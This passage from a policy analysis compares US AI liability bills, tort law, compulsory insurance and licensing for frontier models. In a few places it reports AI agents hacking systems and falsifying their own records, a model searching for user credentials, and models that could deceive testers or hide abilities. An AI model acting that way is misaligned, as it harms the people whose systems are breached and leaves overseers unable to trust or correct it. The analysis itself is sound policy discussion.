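The families would have a better chance if the government had commissioned the dam. Under the RISE Act a client must be a "person", which the bill doesn't define, and federal courts usually presume that the word doesn't include a sovereign government. If a state's water department had hired the engineer, the families could argue that she had no client under the bill and that the developer therefore had no immunity. The AI LEAD Act avoids this problem because it expressly counts government entities as persons. The RISE Act's omission looks like careless drafting, since nobody would deliberately protect a developer when a private dam failed but not when a public one did.

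The engineer's conduct matters too, as the radiologist's did. If she copied the tool's answer without thinking, the developer might lose its immunity, and the families of the people the dam killed could sue them both. If she checked the answer as well as a competent engineer could, she and the developer might both owe nothing. The families could therefore recover less if the engineer was careful than if she was careless.

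The 30-day update rule helps little with a structure that stands for decades. If the developer discovers the tool's mistake two years after the engineer signed her drawings, it can keep its immunity by correcting its public documents within 30 days. The bill does not clearly require the developer to contact professionals who used the tool earlier, and the engineer has no reason to reread the documentation of software she used two years ago. Under the ordinary law of some states, a manufacturer that learns of a serious danger after a sale may have to warn past customers.

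The engineer's firm, the builder and the dam's owner might share responsibility with her, and some American courts have followed *Rylands* in making owners strictly liable when stored water escapes. But the builder may have followed the drawings exactly, and the owner may be a small company whose main asset was the dam. If each death justified $5 million, the damages would be $600 million. An engineer with $10 million of insurance could pay less than 2% of that.

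The AI LEAD Act would give the families a direct claim against the developer, whether or not they had any connection with the engineer. They could argue that the developer should have tested the tool on extreme floods or made it refuse to answer without enough rainfall data. The engineer would be a deployer, but the bill wouldn't make her liable just for using the tool as the developer intended. She could still be liable for malpractice under state law.

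If Congress passed both bills, they would conflict in this case, and neither has a rule to resolve it. The RISE Act gives developers immunity from "civil liability", a term broad enough to include a federal claim under the AI LEAD Act. Courts often treat a specific rule as an exception to a general one, so the developer would probably keep its immunity for professional services but remain liable to everyone else. A sponsor who wanted a different result for disasters could limit the immunity to claims by clients.

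### Specifications as evidence

A developer that published its model specification to gain the RISE Act's immunity would also give evidence to people whom the immunity doesn't cover. The bill doesn't bar the use of such documents in court. Families of people killed by the virus could quote them in an ordinary negligence suit or a suit under the AI LEAD Act, and a company's own statements are normally admissible against it.

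If the specification for the murderer's chatbot prohibited help with biological weapons, that would show that the company foresaw the danger. If its instructions to human raters also penalized refusals of difficult chemistry and biology questions, a jury could conclude that the company knew the risk and rewarded the model for answering anyway. Without the published instructions, the families might not know what to ask for when they demanded the company's internal records.

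A system prompt can also be evidence of careless design. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a prompt that makes a model put great weight on pleasing the user, which helps lead it to agree with a person's delusions. He finds it natural to treat such a prompt as part of the design. The safer alternative may differ by only a sentence, which would make the claimant's case unusually simple.

The specification might help a court decide what counts as a defect. In the Texas case about the Ford pickup, the state's supreme court wanted jurors to ask whether the truck had departed from its intended design. Jurors could not easily apply that test to a language model without knowing what its maker intended, which a public specification states. If the specification requires the model to refuse requests for such instructions, and the model gave them to the murderer, the families could argue that the product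 failed to meet the company's own standard.

Developers would object that no training method makes a model follow every rule every time, so this approach would turn each lapse into a defect. That is a fair objection to automatic liability, but a less persuasive reason to keep the document from the jury, which could also hear how often the model breaks the rule and what the company did about it.

The AI LEAD Act's warranty claim would go further, because the families wouldn't have to prove carelessness or show that anyone had read the specification. Much would depend on the specification's exact wording. "Our model will not help anyone build a biological weapon" would be a strong basis for a claim, while "Our model should refuse such requests" would be weaker because it describes a goal. Ramakrishnan describes Anthropic's constitution as a statement of the developer's intentions, and a court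 might well decide that such a statement isn't a promise.

A model card may be more useful for this purpose, since it contains test results. A claim that the model refused 99.9% of dangerous requests is a statement of fact, and it would be misleading if the company had counted only the easy requests. But the families would still have to show that the model's failure to perform as claimed was a proximate cause of the deaths. If the figure were accurate, anyone reading it would also know that the model had failed to refuse one dangerous request in a thousand.

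The hacking incidents are a real example of how such documents could matter. Anthropic says it had described milder forms of the same reckless behavior in earlier system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. In one, it reported that Claude Mythos Preview had used low-level access to search for user credentials. A lawyer for the hospital families could use that report to argue that a break-in was foreseeable. Anthropic could answer that its pre-release tests gave no warning of behavior this severe, and that it had told the models they were in a simulation.

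That possibility gives companies a reason to write less. Ramakrishnan warns that fear of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks that few outsiders could discover. A legal duty to publish would reduce this temptation because staying silent would also carry legal risk. The RISE Act offers only a reward for publishing, and a company with a large public chatbot might decide that the reward isn't worth giving everyone else evidence to use against it.

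Some of the evidence would also help defendants. If the specification, the rater instructions and the test results all showed serious efforts to prevent biological misuse, the developer could use them to prove that it had taken reasonable care. But in the dam case, if the developer had warned against using the tool for spillways, the families could cite that warning to prove that the engineer was careless, and the developer would still be immune.

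The RISE Act requires developers to keep their current documents public, but not earlier versions, so a family that sues three years after a death may have to get the relevant version from the company or from someone who saved a copy. If the company tightens its specification after the attack, federal evidence rules generally prevent the families from using the new version to prove that the old model was defective. They could use it to show that a safer design was feasible, but only if the company disputed that.

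## Whether lawsuits can do the work of licensing

Even if the families in these cases won, they would be paid only after the deaths that a license is meant to prevent. Lawsuits can replace licensing only if the prospect of paying damages makes developers careful enough in advance. The economist Steven Shavell worked out in the 1980s when that is likely to happen.

### Shavell's four tests

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, named four factors that determine whether lawsuits or safety rules control a danger better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for all the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. He concluded that society's choices between the two were broadly rational. For example, American law relies mostly on lawsuits to make homeowners repair their front steps and mostly on inspectors to keep nuclear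 plants safe.

Lawsuits work best when the company knows much more than the regulator, because the company can then choose its own precautions. A frontier developer knows more about its model than any official, since it has the weights, the training records and the people who built it. But governments know more about some of the worst dangers. Officials who work on defenses against nerve agents can tell whether a chatbot's answer would really help an attacker, and they can't share most of what they know with a company's staff.

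Nobody knows how likely a model is to escape human control. Under liability, each company acts on its own estimate, so a chief executive who puts the chance at one in a million has much less reason to spend money preventing it than one who puts it at one in a thousand. The most optimistic company then takes the fewest precautions, and one careless release may be enough for a disaster. A regulator's estimate could also be wrong, but it would apply to every developer.

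Companies also escape liability when nobody sues. Victims may not know that an AI system hurt them, or may be unable to show whose system it was. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified their own records. Many lawyers would take a case over a catastrophe, but they would still have to trace the harm to one developer. This test favors regulation, though less clearly than it does for air pollution, where thousands of people each suffer a harm too small to be worth a lawsuit.

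Lawsuits usually cost less to run than licensing, because courts spend nothing on products that never hurt anyone, while a licensing office has to examine every applicant. That is a good reason not to license all the software the AI LEAD Act covers, but a weaker reason not to license frontier models, which few companies can build. If those companies released 50 models a year and a thorough examination cost $2 million, the total would be $100 million a year, which is small for this industry, though delays could cost the companies much more.

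Frontier AI does worst on the remaining test, the ability to pay.

### A company that can't pay

A defendant is judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages a court would award. Suppose a company's model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion, and the company could pay at most $50 billion. The expected loss to society is $1 billion a year, so a safeguard that halves the risk is worth $500 million a year.

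The company benefits much less. It would lose $50 billion in the disaster, so its expected loss is $50 million a year, and halving the risk saves it $25 million a year. If victims would win only half the time, the saving drops to $12.5 million. The company would therefore lose money on a safeguard that cost $100 million a year, even though the benefit to society would far exceed that cost.

In general, society's expected yearly loss is *p* × *L*, where *p* is the yearly chance of the disaster and *L* is the loss. The company's expected yearly loss is *w* × *p* × min(*L*, *A*), where *w* is the chance that the victims win and *A* is the most the company can pay. In this example, the company gets 2.5% of the benefit of being careful.

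Strict liability would fix only part of this. It could raise the victims' chance of winning from 50% to nearly 100%, but that would bring the company's saving back up to just $25 million. The main problem is the company's limited wealth, and changing what victims have to prove would not solve it.

The limit also removes the company's reason to make a disaster smaller. Suppose a better emergency shutdown would cut the damage from $1 trillion to $200 billion. The improvement would be worth $800 million a year to society and nothing to the company, which would be bankrupt either way.

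The calculation leaves out some reasons companies have to be careful. Executives don't want to kill people, and they would lose their jobs and reputations along with the company. A company as large as Alphabet could also pay far more than $50 billion. But a startup might be able to pay only $50 million, and halving the risk would then be worth $25,000 a year to it, even if its victims were certain to win in court. Character.AI, which faced much smaller claims, was in bankruptcy court by the autumn of 2026.

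### Weil's remedy

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil accepts that ordinary tort law fails when a catastrophe is too large for anyone to compensate, and he thinks most of the expected harm from AI lies in such catastrophes. He proposes charging developers for that risk earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases.

Suppose the company from the last example sells an AI agent that shuts down a hospital network and does $50 million of damage. Investigators find that the same weakness could have led the agent to shut down the national power grid, the trillion-dollar disaster. The company could pay $50 billion of that loss, leaving $950 billion unpaid. At a 0.1% chance per year, the expected unpaid loss is $950 million a year. If accidents like the one at the hospital happen about once in ten years, a court could make the company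 pay for all of this uncovered risk by adding $9.5 billion in punitive damages each time.

The company can afford $9.5 billion, so the threat of punitive damages is credible. If victims always win their lawsuits, a safeguard that halved both risks would now save the company $475 million a year in expected punitive damages and $25 million a year in expected losses from the disaster itself. The total of $500 million equals the safeguard's value to society.

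Current law wouldn't let lawsuits take the place of licensing. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil names two obstacles: victims usually have to prove negligence, and courts greatly restrict punitive damages, which in most states require proof of something like malice or recklessness. Weil would therefore combine strict liability with a much wider power to award punitive damages. His plan also includes compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College (2026), which announced a talk by him in February.

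The proposal depends on small accidents having the same causes as large ones. Weil concedes that it has a "Goodhart problem", named after the rule that a measure stops being useful once people start aiming at it. A company could eliminate the small accidents that lead to lawsuits, which also serve as warnings, without making a catastrophe much less likely. For example, the developer of the hospital agent might train it never to break into hospital systems but leave it just as likely to break into others.

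Weil would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest way to prevent the small accident would also reduce the uninsurable risk. If a better-isolated test environment would prevent both, the company would owe the full amount. If the cheapest fix were a list of hospitals to avoid, it would owe almost nothing extra. This is the right principle, but a jury would have to apply it to a disaster that has never happened, estimating its chance, its cost, and how far a particular safeguard would reduce the risk. If the jurors put the yearly chance of the grid failure at 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the award would fall from $9.5 billion to $950 million.

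The Constitution is another obstacle. In 2003 the Supreme Court threw out $145 million in punitive damages for a couple who had received $1 million in compensation, and said that few awards of more than nine times the compensation would be lawful. The hospital award would be 190 times the compensation. In 2007 the Court added that a jury may not punish a defendant for injuring people who aren't part of the case. Weil's supporters could answer that the award reflects a risk the company took, not injuries to strangers, but judges might well reject an argument that leads to such large awards.

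A disaster may also happen without a smaller accident first. The man who spread a virus in an airport needed to succeed only once, and no earlier lawsuit would have made the developer pay for the risk.

Weil says most objections come from people who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe or that legislators would ever pass his plan. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung are harder to dismiss, because they take catastrophic risk seriously and still think tort law should mostly fill gaps until Congress regulates. Weil replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability "directly addresses the core policy problem", which is that developers put other people at risk. Liability does address that problem, but only for losses the company can pay, and his plan needs new punitive damages and compulsory insurance to cover the rest.

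The AI LEAD Act contains neither part of the plan. It sets no standard or formula for punitive damages, so a family seeking them under the act would have to persuade a judge that "damages" in its list of remedies includes punitive damages. The family could also seek them in a state-law claim. Congress could instead use Weil's formula to set the bill's civil penalties, whose amount is not yet settled. That would leave the calculation to a judge with expert advice and avoid giving one hospital a $9.5 billion windfall.

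### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear model

Neither the AI LEAD Act nor the RISE Act requires developers to carry insurance. Car owners in nearly every state must have it, because many drivers couldn't pay for the injuries they cause. A similar rule for AI would guarantee victims some money. It could also improve safety, since insurers who pay for accidents have reason to inspect their customers and charge the careless ones more.

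If a company could insure against the whole trillion-dollar loss, the premium would have to be at least $1 billion a year. Halving the risk would then save about $500 million in premiums, so the company would have the right incentive to reduce risk without punitive damages. But no insurer could pay a $1 trillion claim. Insurers also set prices from past claims, and there are none for this kind of disaster.

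The nuclear industry has had the same problem since the 1950s. Private insurers wouldn't cover a major reactor accident, and companies wouldn't build reactors without cover. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which it extended in 2024 for another 40 years. The operator of each large power plant must buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every operator must contribute up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, in yearly installments. There are about 95 reactors, so the insurance and contributions together come to roughly $16 billion.

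In a serious accident, victims don't have to prove that anyone was careless, and the insurance covers suppliers and builders as well as the operator. In return, nobody in the industry owes anything above the limit, and Congress has promised only to consider what to do about damage beyond that.

Sharing the cost of an accident gives nuclear plant operators a reason to watch each other, because a careless plant in Ohio could cost a company in Arizona hundreds of millions of dollars. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the operators set up an institute that inspects and rates their plants. Half a dozen AI developers might do the same if each had to help pay for the others' disasters, and they understand each other's technology better than any insurer does. The drawback is that the company at fault pays only part of the damages.

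The American system's $16 billion limit is also low for a catastrophe. The Fukushima disaster in Japan cost well over $100 billion, several times that limit, and $16 billion would cover 1.6% of the trillion-dollar disaster. An AI fund of that size would help the families after a subway attack but do little to deter the largest risks.

Price-Anderson also works alongside licensing rather than replacing it. A reactor operator needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and must show that it is insured to keep that license. Weil's insurance rule would need something similar. If the required coverage rises with a model's dangerous capabilities, somebody has to measure those capabilities before release and stop a developer from releasing the model without enough coverage. That amounts to a mild form of licensing in which insurers make most of the decisions.

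### Does liability make people safer?

These arguments all depend on people becoming more careful when they have to pay for accidents. Economists have tested this with small aircraft. Because planes last for decades, manufacturers faced lawsuits over aircraft they had built in the 1930s and 1940s. Sales of new planes fell from about 18,000 in 1978 to 928 in 1994. That year Congress passed a law that ended manufacturers' liability for small planes more than 18 years old.

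The age limit created a useful experiment because manufacturers couldn't change how they had designed a plane 18 years earlier, so any sudden change in safety had to come from owners and pilots. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) used a sample of 20,000 aircraft from government records covering 1982 to 2003. It compared accidents in planes on either side of the age limit, before and after the law, and adjusted for age, model and year of construction.

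After liability ended, a plane's chance of having an accident in a given year fell by roughly 11%, from about 0.74%. The result was almost the same for planes that turned 18 in the years after 1994. When the two economists reran the analysis as if Congress had passed the law in 1987, the effect disappeared, which suggests that the law was the cause. The final version of the study put the drop at about 13.6%, as Tabarrok wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013).

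The explanation seems to be that pilots who could no longer sue took more care. They flew much less at night, retired some old planes, and were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. Economists call the earlier carelessness moral hazard, meaning that people take more risks when somebody else will pay.

That is a reason to make deployers of AI share the liability, as Paul Ohm proposed. But the study has little bearing on harm to strangers. People in a subway can't protect themselves from a nerve agent by being more careful, so making it harder for their families to sue wouldn't save anyone.

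The paper also does not show how liability affects manufacturers, because its method depends on holding their designs fixed. Its theory predicts that manufacturers spend less on safety as their share of the losses falls. If the law makes the manufacturer pay 70% of every loss and the user 30%, preventing a $10 loss saves the manufacturer $7 and the user $3. No fixed split makes both of them careful enough. A negligence rule can do better because a court can make whichever party was careless pay for the whole loss, but the court has to find out who that was.

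*Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) found that liability made flying more dangerous by reducing sales of new planes. Manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986. According to the study, this cut sales of new aircraft by 90%, so people kept flying old ones, and the aging fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Some buyers turned to homemade planes, which crash more often. Fuel prices and recessions probably explain some of the fall in sales, so the effect of liability may be smaller than these figures suggest.

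AI could have a similar problem. If lawsuits made a hospital's supplier withdraw its newest model, the hospital might keep using an older one with weaker safeguards, or download a free model from a foreign company that no American court can reach.

Evidence from medicine suggests that the threat of larger damages awards can prevent some injuries. In *The deterrent effect of tort law* (2022), Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black studied five states that limited malpractice damages for pain and suffering between 2003 and 2005. They compared trends in avoidable injuries to hospital patients in those states with trends in states that had not introduced a limit. Patient safety gradually got worse in the five states after the change.

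The medical study seems more relevant to developers, because it concerns professionals who control most of the risk and patients who control very little. A limit on damages also works much like a company's inability to pay, since in both cases the injurer's costs stop rising while the harm continues to grow. But hospitals treat millions of patients and can learn from frequent mistakes. We can't learn from these studies whether liability deters a disaster that has never happened, and the calculation above gives good reason to think it would do so only weakly.

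### The Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill in 2025 that would rely on government testing rather than lawsuits. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing program for models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over a model's code, training data and weights. The department's testers would try to break through the model's safeguards as a skilled attacker would, and would look for scheming, which the bill defines as deceiving the people in charge, for example by hiding abilities.

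The Energy Department is a sensible choice because it runs the laboratories that design America's nuclear weapons, so it already has secure computers and staff who know classified information about weapons. The bill provides for classified tests, which a private company couldn't run by itself.

A developer that released a model without taking part would owe at least $1 million a day, even if nobody had been hurt. In the earlier example, the threat of lawsuits made a safeguard worth $12.5 million a year to the company. This fine would exceed that amount by the thirteenth day. A very large company might still be able to afford $1 million a day, but the bill would allow a higher fine.

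The bill, however, requires developers to submit to testing but doesn't require their models to pass. If the department found that a model would help people make a nerve agent, it would write a report and recommend precautions, but the developer could still release the model immediately. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) also says that the bill gives the department no power to regulate and no new money. It nevertheless calls the bill "a de facto regulatory scheme" and says it would certainly grow into a real one.

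That growth is part of the plan. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend a permanent system to Congress, including standards and licensing requirements, and update the recommendation every year. It would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Congress would collect evidence before deciding on licensing, which is reasonable when experts disagree about the danger. But AI can change a lot in a year, and a dangerous model could be released while the department was writing its report.

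The bill also defines deployment as giving someone outside the company access to the model. A developer could therefore use a model internally without breaking the ban, although it would still have to take part in the program. The computing threshold has the same weakness as the one in the Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill, since many of the best models now fall below it. The department could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to pass a new law for it to take effect.

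By September 2026 the two senators were pressing for a vote. After AI agents hacked public websites, the senators wrote to congressional leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough," Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

### The MONITOR Act and the case for licensing

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, went further with the MONITOR Act (Targeted News Service, December 3, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls it "a full-on licensing regime", because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee the system and could block dangerous models. Independent organizations would do the testing, so the government wouldn't have to hire all the experts itself.

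Schiff (2026) had set out his reasons in September in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. He argued that Congress had already failed once by letting technology companies regulate themselves on social media. He wanted independent monitors inside AI companies and a law that applied to all of them.

The strongest argument for requiring approval is that it works even on companies that could never pay for a disaster. Suppose a developer expects to earn $10 billion a year from a new model. If the regulator refuses to approve it until the developer adds a safeguard, each three months of delay costs the developer $2.5 billion. That is 200 times the $12.5 million a year that the threat of lawsuits was worth. A startup with no money also has a reason to comply, because it wants to release its product.

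Approval also doesn't require anyone to prove afterwards which model helped the attacker, or to find the attacker's chat logs. It can be worth a lot even if it works badly. In the example of the trillion-dollar disaster, the $100 million spent examining 50 models a year would pay for itself if it reduced the 0.1% risk by a tenth.

### The case against licensing

The examiners might not manage even that, because they would have only a few weeks to judge a system that its own developers only partly understand. A model could also deceive its testers, which the Hawley–Blumenthal bill treats as a real possibility, and then behave differently after release. Approval might also lead the public to trust a model too much.

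Officials have their own incentive to be too cautious. If they approve a model that kills 1,000 people, everyone will know who approved it, but if they delay a model that would have found 1,000 people's cancers earlier, nobody will ever identify those patients. Critics have long accused the Food and Drug Administration of excessive caution for this reason. Zvi Mowshowitz was right that approving a dangerous model is the worst error for catastrophic risk, but most applications would be for models that are merely useful.

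A government that can block models can also use that power to pressure the companies that make them. An administration could delay a developer whose chatbot criticized the president, and cite security as the reason. Licensing might even help a few people control the most powerful AI, an outcome the AI Futures Project fears. Courts could review a refusal, but a company that had to wait a year for a ruling might prefer to change its chatbot. Using independent testers, as the MONITOR Act does, makes such abuse harder but not impossible.

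Politicians who oppose regulation mostly talk about growth and competition. House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress should "not smother American innovation", and President Trump wrote that strong regulation would drive AI companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to Solender. A few weeks of testing is unlikely to bankrupt an AI company. The concern about competition is more serious, because an American license can't stop a Chinese company from publishing weights that a criminal could download, but lawsuits can't stop that either.

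Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX". Yet Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize what his administration already does. If they are right, the practical choice is between approval under a published law, whose rules a company can read and challenge, and approval through informal pressure.

These objections are strong reasons to keep licensing narrow, but weaker reasons to rely on lawsuits for catastrophes. A court would face the same scientific uncertainty years later, and the company might have no money left to pay damages.

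### Using both

Hawley treated liability as an addition to government oversight, not a substitute for it. He introduced the testing bill on September 29, 2025, the same day as the AI LEAD Act, and the two bills have consecutive numbers, S. 2937 and S. 2938.

Economic theory supports combining liability with regulation. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) assumes that a regulator doesn't know everything and that injurers sometimes escape lawsuits or can't pay. Under those assumptions, neither system alone reduces risk by the right amount, and using both is generally best. A safety rule can force a minimum level of care on companies too poor to fear lawsuits. Liability then gives richer companies a reason to do more than the rule requires, in ways the regulator hadn't thought of.

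Several 2026 proposals, including the SAFE AI Act, follow this approach. Senate negotiators were also working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

A law that combines licensing with liability has to settle whether approval protects a company from lawsuits. US law treats drugs and some medical devices differently on this point. Diana Levine lost her forearm to gangrene after an injection of an anti-nausea drug. The Food and Drug Administration had approved the drug and its label, but the Supreme Court let her keep her damages in 2009 because the manufacturer could have given a stronger warning. In 2008, the Court had ruled against a patient injured when a heart catheter burst during surgery, because Congress had barred most such claims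 over medical devices that went through the agency's strictest review.

The rule on drugs seems better for AI. A developer will often discover a danger months after the regulator has approved its model, and if approval ended its liability, the developer would have little financial reason to tell anyone.

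## State law and the two bills' fate in Congress

The patient with the burst heart catheter lost in the Supreme Court because a federal statute overrode his state-law claims. People harmed by AI could lose the same way, since the lawsuits over chatbots and suicide rest mainly on state law. The two Senate bills would treat state law very differently.

### Which state claims would survive

The RISE Act would override "any claim" under state law over an AI error in professional services, but only if the developer has qualified for immunity. Developers would therefore determine, product by product, how much state law still applies. If a hospital uses two radiology tools and only one developer has published its specification, a patient's right to sue could depend on which tool the hospital used to read her scan.

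States could not opt out of the RISE Act's immunity. If Ohio made developers of diagnostic software strictly liable for missed tumors, a developer with immunity would not be liable under that law. Similarly, if a state had enacted the Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill before the dam collapsed, the RISE Act would cancel the liability that law imposed, unless the developer had been reckless.

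The clause covers only claims over errors, so California could still fine a company for failing to publish a safety framework. The outcome is less clear if a state attorney general seeks penalties because a company carelessly exaggerated its tool's accuracy to doctors. State consumer protection laws often don't require proof that the company knew its claim was false, while the bill exempts only claims of fraud and knowing misrepresentation. The attorney general could argue that the case is about advertising, not an error, but the company would have a serious defense because the Senate text's definition of an error includes a product's failure to do what it represents itself as able to do.

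The AI LEAD Act would displace state law only where the two conflict, and states could keep or pass stronger protections. Leake & Andersson describe the Act as a safety net of minimal protection. The family of the boy with the AI girlfriend could bring the federal claim in a state whose courts refuse to treat chatbots as products, and could bring both federal and state claims elsewhere. Ohio's law would probably survive. A state law that gave developers immunity, like the one Illinois considered, could not block a federal claim.

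The bill protects stronger state rules that "align with the principles of harm prevention, accountability, and transparency". A company sued under Ohio's law might argue that the bill doesn't protect that law, because making a careful developer pay has nothing to do with accountability. The argument is weak, but a court would have to consider it.

### Why state courts and legislatures matter

Megan Garcia won her ruling under Florida law, and nine attorneys general have sued OpenAI under their own states' laws. California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for frontier developers, while Congress has passed none. A group such as the Tech Justice Law Project therefore has more to lose from broad preemption than from Congress doing nothing.

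Federal officials can also challenge a state's AI law in court without waiting for Congress. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) gives the example of Colorado's AI Act, which would have required companies to tell people when AI played a part in certain decisions. Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the act on April 9, 2026. Two weeks later, the Justice Department joined the case against the state, and Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. The court blocked enforcement three days later, and state lawmakers began replacing the act with a narrower one.

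Ordinary negligence law is harder to challenge this way than a single new statute, which a judge can suspend, because the duty to take reasonable care has developed over centuries of cases and applies to everybody. Only Congress could easily remove that duty for AI developers, so the wording of any federal preemption clause matters a great deal to people who sue them.

### The case for one national rule

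A developer usually releases the same model in all 50 states and can't easily sell a more restricted version in only some of them, so the strictest state may in effect set the rules for people who never voted for its legislators. Juries could also disagree about the same product. One might find a self-harm filter too weak, while another might find that a stronger filter would have made the app useless.

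Supporters of a federal standard say it would reduce the fragmentation of state law for companies that operate across state lines, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. Senator Lummis made a similar case for the RISE Act, saying it "creates predictable standards" (Senator Cynthia Lummis's office). Unlike a large company, a startup with five employees can't hire lawyers who know every state's law.

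This is a real burden, though carmakers and toy companies have long dealt with it. A single rule also has a drawback when nobody knows which rule is best. States can try different approaches and copy the ones that work, as Illinois did when it built on the other states' safety laws by adding audits. Opponents also object that preemption could remove state protections before Congress has created anything stronger.

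Neither Senate bill would create a single national rule. The RISE Act would make the law uniform only for professional errors, and only for developers that accept its terms. The same chatbot would remain subject to 50 states' laws when people used it at home. The AI LEAD Act would add a federal claim to existing state claims, despite the promise of "more predictable legal outcomes" in its findings. Developers would know the minimum standard everywhere, but they would have to follow federal rules as well as those of the 50 states.

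### From introduction to December 2026

Lummis introduced her bill on June 12, 2025, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee the same day. It was still there a year later, according to U.S. Senate records, and had no cosponsors. LegiPlex's *US Federal Senate Bill SB2081* lists no companion bill in the House. The committee appears to have held no hearing on the bill and no markup, where members amend a bill and vote on whether to send it to the full Senate.

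The bill's effective date, December 1, 2025, has passed. If Congress enacted the bill unchanged today, it would apply to conduct from that date on, and a patient whose tumor an AI tool missed in March 2026 could lose a claim she already has. This would seldom happen, because the developer would need to have published everything required, including its instructions to human raters, before deployment, when the law offered it nothing for doing so. Still, any new version should have a later date.

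The AI LEAD Act drew somewhat more support. Durbin introduced it on September 29, 2025, with Hawley as its only cosponsor, and it went to the Judiciary Committee. The next cosponsors were Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, and Angus King, a Maine independent, who joined on March 18, 2026. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, followed the next day, according to U.S. Senate records. The bill then had five sponsors among the 100 senators, including both Democrats and Republicans.

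As of June 2026, the Senate's last recorded action on the AI LEAD Act was its referral to committee. The bill appears to have had no hearing of its own, no markup and no House companion. Durbin and Hawley introduced it after the parents had testified. Hawley's September 2026 hearing on rogue agents was in a subcommittee of the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, which doesn't control the bill.

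This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and every bill that hasn't become law by then dies. Senators could still attach either bill to a larger one in December, but there is no sign that anyone is trying. A senator can reintroduce the same text in the new Congress, where it gets a new number and starts over in committee without cosponsors.

Neither Durbin nor Lummis sought re-election in 2026, so someone else will have to reintroduce their bills. Hawley, whose term runs until 2031, could easily bring back the AI LEAD Act. The RISE Act has no obvious new sponsor, since no senator besides Lummis signed on to it.

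### Blackburn's version of the AI LEAD Act

On March 18, 2026, the day before she cosponsored the AI LEAD Act, Blackburn released a discussion draft of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, whose name is an acronym of its longer official title. The draft contained most of the AI LEAD Act. It runs to nearly 300 pages and covers subjects as different as copyright and the electricity costs of data centers.

Title VII of the draft keeps the name "AI LEAD Act" and copies that bill's four routes to damages, rules on deployers and ban on unfair contract terms almost word for word. Title VI contains the testing program from Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, with the same minimum fine of $1 million a day. The draft would therefore have combined both parts of Hawley's approach, lawsuits and federal testing, in one law.

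Among other important changes, Blackburn's draft replaces the AI LEAD Act's much broader definition of AI with the U.S. Code's, which the RISE Act also uses. The narrower definition answers one of the best criticisms of the original bill. Under the Code, an AI system takes in information about its surroundings, automatically builds a model from it and uses that model to suggest options. A spreadsheet that applies a fixed formula probably wouldn't qualify, and neither would a simple thermostat.

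She also left out the findings, including the statement that chatbots had exploited teenagers who then died, and dropped the provision applying the bill to old injuries. The draft would generally take effect 180 days after enactment, and courts usually presume that a new liability law doesn't cover past conduct. That is fairer to companies, but it means families like the Raines probably couldn't use the new claim.

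The most significant change for the states is that the draft omits the AI LEAD Act's protection for stronger state rules. Like that bill, Title VII of the draft would override only conflicting state law. But the draft's parts on children's online safety and AI companions do protect stronger state rules, so a company could argue that Congress meant to leave states less room on liability.

A separate clause near the end preserves any "generally applicable law, such as a body of common law", so the boy's family could still sue for ordinary negligence. Ohio's special rule for diagnostic software would be less secure, because a developer would argue that it applies only to AI and conflicts with the federal requirement to prove a defect. Ohio could answer that the clause also mentions laws that "may address artificial intelligence".

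Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) expects many state laws to survive, even though the bill's full title describes it as eliminating "Regulatory Interstate Chaos". It warns companies against dropping their state compliance programs.

The draft still has several of the original's problems. It does not make clear whether strict liability requires proof of a safer design. It requires defects to be assessed "at the time of sale or distribution", so it might not cover a model that escapes during testing. Its rule on shared fault is also contradictory.

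The draft contains no version of the RISE Act's immunity. Its closest provision would bar federal agencies from buying language models that don't meet standards of political neutrality. A vendor could help show that its model meets them by disclosing its system prompt and specifications. Disclosure could therefore help the vendor win government contracts, but it would not take away anyone's right to sue.

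### The White House's warning

Two days after Blackburn released her draft, the Trump White House published its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a four-page list of recommendations to Congress. Crossan, Franco and Serafino (2026), in *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, note that it is nonbinding.

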